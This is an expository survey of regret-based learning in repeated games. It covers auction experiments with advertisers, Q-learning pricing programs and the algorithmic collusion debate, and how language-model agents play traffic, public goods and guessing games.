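Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, used an experiment in which they had randomly assigned each player in a group of five a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. The 120 participants played one auction per second for 25 minutes and could change their bids at any time. Half the groups used the generalised second-price rule, and the other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. Under each rule, players in half the groups knew their values, and the rest had to deduce them from their payoffs.

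Participants changed their bids more often as the session went on, even under the VCG rule with known values, where the equilibrium prediction is clearest. But their regret fell, and over the second half of the session it was between 10 and 20 per cent of the best fixed bid's payoff, depending on the treatment.

The regret method estimated values about as accurately as methods that assume equilibrium, which had to be designed separately for each payment rule.

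| Payment rule | Method | Typical error in estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Smallest regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.4% |
| Generalised second-price | Smallest regret | 25.5% |
| Generalised second-price | Best reply to the distribution of other bids | 28.9% |
| Generalised second-price | Equilibrium with VCG prices | 30.6% |

Only the difference from the last method was statistically significant. All the methods misjudged the same players. Under the VCG rule, the regret method's error was around 40 per cent for players with the lowest value and 13 per cent for those with the highest. Low-value players bid too much, so the method overestimated their values. Under the second-price rule, its estimate of the lowest value averaged 137 per cent of the true figure.

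The low-value players lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while the highest-value players lost less than 6 per cent. The percentages overstate the gap, because low-value players earn little even when they bid well, but the low-value players also lost more in coins. Since the experimenters assigned values at random, differences in skill or education cannot explain the pattern. Nisan and Noti suggest that bidders who ought to lose most auctions become frustrated and keep trying to win.

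They also found that using an average of all possible values as the estimate, with more weight on those with lower regret, reduced the errors significantly. This makes sense if people reduce their regret without minimising it. The subjects bid by hand, though, so bidding software may not share their bias.

### Predicting the response to a price change

A search company that wants to change its auction rules also needs to know how advertisers will respond. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) models an advertiser who chooses among k actions, such as bids. Each action has a fixed average value and a cost that changes every round. The company sees the costs and the choices but never the rewards.

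Each choice rules out some combinations of values. If an advertiser that makes no mistakes chooses A when A costs 0.50 and B costs 0.30, A must be worth at least 0.20 more to it than B. If it later chooses B when A costs 0.60 and B costs 0.10, A can be worth at most 0.50 more. When A costs 0.40 and B costs 0.10, A is the better choice for about 62 per cent of the remaining combinations, so the method predicts A. Each wrong prediction shrinks the set of possible values. Allowing some regret loosens the limits.

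Alaei and colleagues judge the method by the regret its predicted actions would incur, because nobody can predict a choice between two equally good actions. If the advertiser's regret over T rounds is at most f(T), the method's regret is at most of order k⁴·(f(T) + 1)·log T, where k is the number of actions. They did not test this theoretical guarantee on data, and with ten actions k⁴ is 10,000. Their assumption is also stronger than ordinary low regret, because they measure the advertiser's regret against the best action in each round, given that round's costs, rather than against one fixed action.

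### Pricing programs that learn by trial

Analysts have to make assumptions about how advertisers learn, but a pricing program learns by the rule its programmer wrote. In the best-known simulations, published by Emilio Calvano and co-authors in 2020, two programs set prices for competing products at the same time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rebuilt the simulation and tested its interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026).

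The programs use Q-learning in its full form, which adds two features to the averaging rule. A program keeps separate scores for each state, meaning each pair of prices the firms charged in the last round, and it counts future profits as well as current ones. After charging price k in state s, earning profit x and arriving in state s′, it sets

new q(s, k) = (1 − w)·q(s, k) + w·(x + γ·highest score in s′)

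with w = 0.15 and γ = 0.95. With 15 possible prices there are 225 states and 3,375 scores. The programs explore by the epsilon-greedy rule, and ε shrinks towards zero.

Each unit costs the firms 1 to produce. The equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.93. In the rebuilt simulation, the programs charged about 1.78 on average, two thirds of the way from the first to the second. At that price each firm earns about 0.32 a round. If one firm cut its price to 1.60, its profit for that round would rise to about 0.35 and its rival's would fall to about 0.23. High prices therefore last only if something stops the programs from undercutting each other.

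### Punishment or incomplete exploration

When Calvano and co-authors forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to the high price. They concluded that the programs kept prices high by learning to punish undercutting, which made it unprofitable. If so, the programs act much like a cartel, which is why the simulations attracted the attention of competition authorities.

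In a 2023 paper, Calvano and co-authors distinguished genuine collusion, in which punishment sustains high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the programs have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. They classified their own result as genuine because of how the programs responded to price cuts and because prices depended on how much weight the programs gave to future profits. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) makes a similar case for a pricing algorithm that plays win-stay, lose-shift, which keeps an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. After a price cut, both firms charge low prices for a while and then return to high ones, so a firm that undercuts gains briefly and then loses.

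Other researchers attribute the high prices to exploration. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) shows that the lock-in mechanism described earlier can produce them without any punishment. If all scores start at zero and both programs happen to charge the same high price throughout the experimentation phase, only that price has a positive score at the end, so both keep charging it. The same mechanism can lock in the competitive price, so the outcome depends on chance early choices. Chica and colleagues prove that such lock-in occurs with positive probability, but their lower bound comes from a single path of play, so it doesn't show how common lock-in is.

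They also give conditions on the learned scores under which the programs do punish, for example with a grim trigger strategy, which charges the high price until somebody undercuts it and the low price from then on. Grim trigger strategies are an equilibrium if the firms care enough about the future, while charging the high price whatever the rival does generally is not.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs for 2 million rounds each, then switched learning off and examined the rules the programs had ended up with. Several results count against the punishment explanation:

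- After a forced price cut, 98 per cent of pairs returned to their earlier prices, as in the original simulations. But when the researchers forced one program to raise its price, the other still responded with a price cut in 960 pairs.
- In 914 pairs, all 225 states led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. A return to high prices would therefore follow any disturbance, whatever caused it.
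- The single-round cut did not pay in 92 per cent of pairs. However, the best possible response to the partner's fixed rule raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average, and in all but one pair at least one program could have gained.
- When the researchers paired programs from different training runs, the average price fell from 67 per cent of the way between the equilibrium and monopoly prices to 13 per cent.

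The third result is the strongest, because a punishment that leaves deviation profitable does not deter it. The other results are easier to reconcile with punishment. A trigger rule may respond to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase. Programs from different runs may also have settled on different prices, so each may treat the other's usual price as a departure. Calvano and co-authors had found that profits fell sharply when they re-paired programs, then partly recovered as learning continued.

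The evidence is also mixed on whether the programs' play is an equilibrium. Calvano and co-authors reported that in about half of their sessions neither program could gain by deviating from the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute this, but they found a profitable deviation in nearly every pair of programs they studied. Most of these pairs trained for a fixed number of rounds, while the original programs trained until their choices were stable. Only five pairs followed the original procedure.

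Both sides agree that the prices are high and that the programs' response to a price cut looks like punishment. The 2026 results cast doubt on whether this response keeps prices high in the standard simulation, but they do not rule out punishment by other programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Asker and co-authors in which programs that gave no weight to future profits reached competitive prices once they also updated the scores of prices they had not charged. With these updates, a program can learn that undercutting is profitable without having tried it.

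The amount of training limits how directly the simulations apply to markets. Two million rounds would take nearly four years at one price change a minute. A firm would probably have to train such a program in a simulation and then use it against competitors it had not trained with. In that situation, the coordination largely disappears until the programs learn again.

### Language models and regret

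A language model that plays a game has no stored scores for its actions unless someone adds them. Its parameters stay fixed during play, and it can respond to earlier rounds only through their description in its prompt.

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models the past losses of every action and asked them for the probability of playing each action in the next round. In most of the tests, including randomly generated games with three or four players, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than a tuned version of Hedge. It also did well on a sequence in which the better action alternates, because it recognised the pattern. A player who always picks the action with the lowest total loss so far does badly on that sequence.

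It failed when noise hid the alternation. It also failed against an opponent who saw its probabilities and gave a loss of 10 to the action it was more likely to choose and 0 to the other. Against this opponent, a player can avoid regret only by choosing the two actions with nearly equal probability.

That study tested models that are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. The 2026 comparison of people and language models examined what the models track about an opponent, and newer models found patterns faster than people did. A model that can exploit patterns may do better than any fixed action, so low regret is a weak test of how well such a model plays. Later research has also examined more closely how the wording of the history affects play.

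### A traffic game in eight formats

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) repeated a laboratory experiment in which 18 people chose routes for 40 rounds, but replaced the people with 18 agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first game, drivers on either of two routes lost 210 points plus 10 for every driver on that route. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and each driver loses 300 points.

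The second game adds a free bridge that joins the cheap half of one route to the cheap half of the other. Taking the bridge saves a driver at least 30 points whatever the others do. But when all 18 drivers take it, they pay 360 points each and are all worse off than without the bridge, a result known as Braess's paradox.

The researchers varied the history in the prompt in three ways. It contained either the full transcript, including the agent's earlier reasoning, or a summary of each round. It reported either payoffs or regret, here meaning how much better the best route would have been in that round. It showed either everyone's choices or only the agent's own. The table gives the average number of drivers on the bridge route in the second game.

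| What the history reported | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own route only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own route only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Hedge averaged 13.9 drivers on the bridge, Exp3 13.8, and the human subjects 14.8. Hedge was closer to the human subjects than the language model was in any format, while the model came closer to equilibrium when it was given a summary of its regret.

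This doesn't show that GPT-4o learns better than Hedge. The prompt described the cost of every road, so the model could have worked out that the bridge was best before the first round, whereas Hedge and Exp3 had to learn it from payoffs. Hedge would also have moved towards the bridge sooner with a larger step. The researchers rescaled payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, which turned the minimum advantage of 30 points into 0.075. With their step of 0.75, an advantage that small changes the probabilities slowly.

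In the first game, every format averaged about nine drivers per route, but the numbers swung widely around that average. With full transcripts, the emptier road typically had about 15 per cent of the drivers, compared with 40 per cent with summaries. The researchers read the agents' reasoning informally and concluded that agents with full transcripts often responded only to the latest round. A player who does that behaves like the Cournot special case of experience-weighted attraction, and when all players do it, they rush to the emptier road together.

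Park and colleagues had found the opposite effect in one of their tests, where GPT-4 had much higher regret with a summary than with the raw history. Their summary gave only each action's total loss, which hides any pattern over time, whereas Goodyear and colleagues' summary listed every round and mainly left out the agent's own earlier reasoning. Summaries therefore seem to help by removing clutter, but they can hurt if they also remove the order of events.

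Another way to stabilise play is to have a fixed formula, rather than the language model, update the choice probabilities. In Sun and Li's (2025) *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, the language model only judges which routes went well each day, and the formula raises the probabilities of those routes by steps that shrink over time. On three road networks, play quickly approached equilibrium, whereas it remained unstable when the model made the whole decision. Unlike a payoff formula, the model can judge experiences that are hard to reduce to one number, such as a long wait followed by a seat on the train.

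### Players of fixed depth

Some language models barely change their play. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 at six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a public goods game with groups of four, each player could contribute up to 20 tokens a round, and each contributed token returned 0.4 to every member. Over ten rounds, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose on average at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

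The models could respond to others when asked directly. When the prompt stated the other players' average contribution, the largest model raised its own by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token in that average, much like people who cooperate if others do. But it did not revise its play during the repeated game as people do. It cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but it did not defect in the final round when the prompt announced that round.

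Teo interprets this as the model having a fixed depth of reasoning for a given type of game. Results from one-shot guessing games support the idea that depth depends on the model and its instructions. In *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025), Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 3.5 matched the average human depth almost exactly, but only with a detailed biography and questions to think through. Similar additions moved the larger Claude Sonnet 3.7 further from human play.

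A payoff-based learning rule clearly fails to explain Teo's result, since contributing less always pays more in this game and people started to learn this within ten rounds. But the result covers one family of fairly small models, and larger ones behave differently. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark of 25 models in which models did defect in the last round. Goodyear and colleagues' agents also moved steadily towards equilibrium when they had summaries. The evidence supports the view that small models play a fixed strategy in short games, but it does not show that language models in general cannot learn from payoffs.

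### Which assumption fails for which agent

| | Advertisers | Q-learning pricing programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Own clicks and costs | Own profit and both firms' last prices | The rules of the game and whatever history the prompt contains |
| Exploration | Frequent bid changes, often without a clear purpose | Random prices at a rate that shrinks to zero | No set rate; some randomness in the output |
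| Speed | Regret levelled off within about 750 auctions in the laboratory | About 2 million rounds of training | Sometimes near equilibrium within 40 rounds, sometimes no learning in ten |

The assumption that every advertiser has low regret is doubtful. It held fairly well for bidders with high values but badly for those with low values, so a search engine that relies on it would overestimate what its least successful advertisers can afford. An advertiser's value per click may also change during the week, and the method would wrongly count that change as regret.

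For pricing programs, the update formula is exact, but it is wrong to assume that the scores reflect what each price would earn. Exploration stops while many prices still have wrong scores, and the other program keeps changing during training, so a score may be based on a strategy that program no longer uses.

Language models depart furthest from the learning rules. Under those rules, a player's choices depend on the payoffs it has observed, so two players with the same record should behave alike. But the GPT-4o agents in the traffic game chose differently when they received the same kind of payoff record as a summary instead of a full transcript. Predicting such an agent's choices therefore requires knowing how the prompt presents the payoffs as well as what they were.
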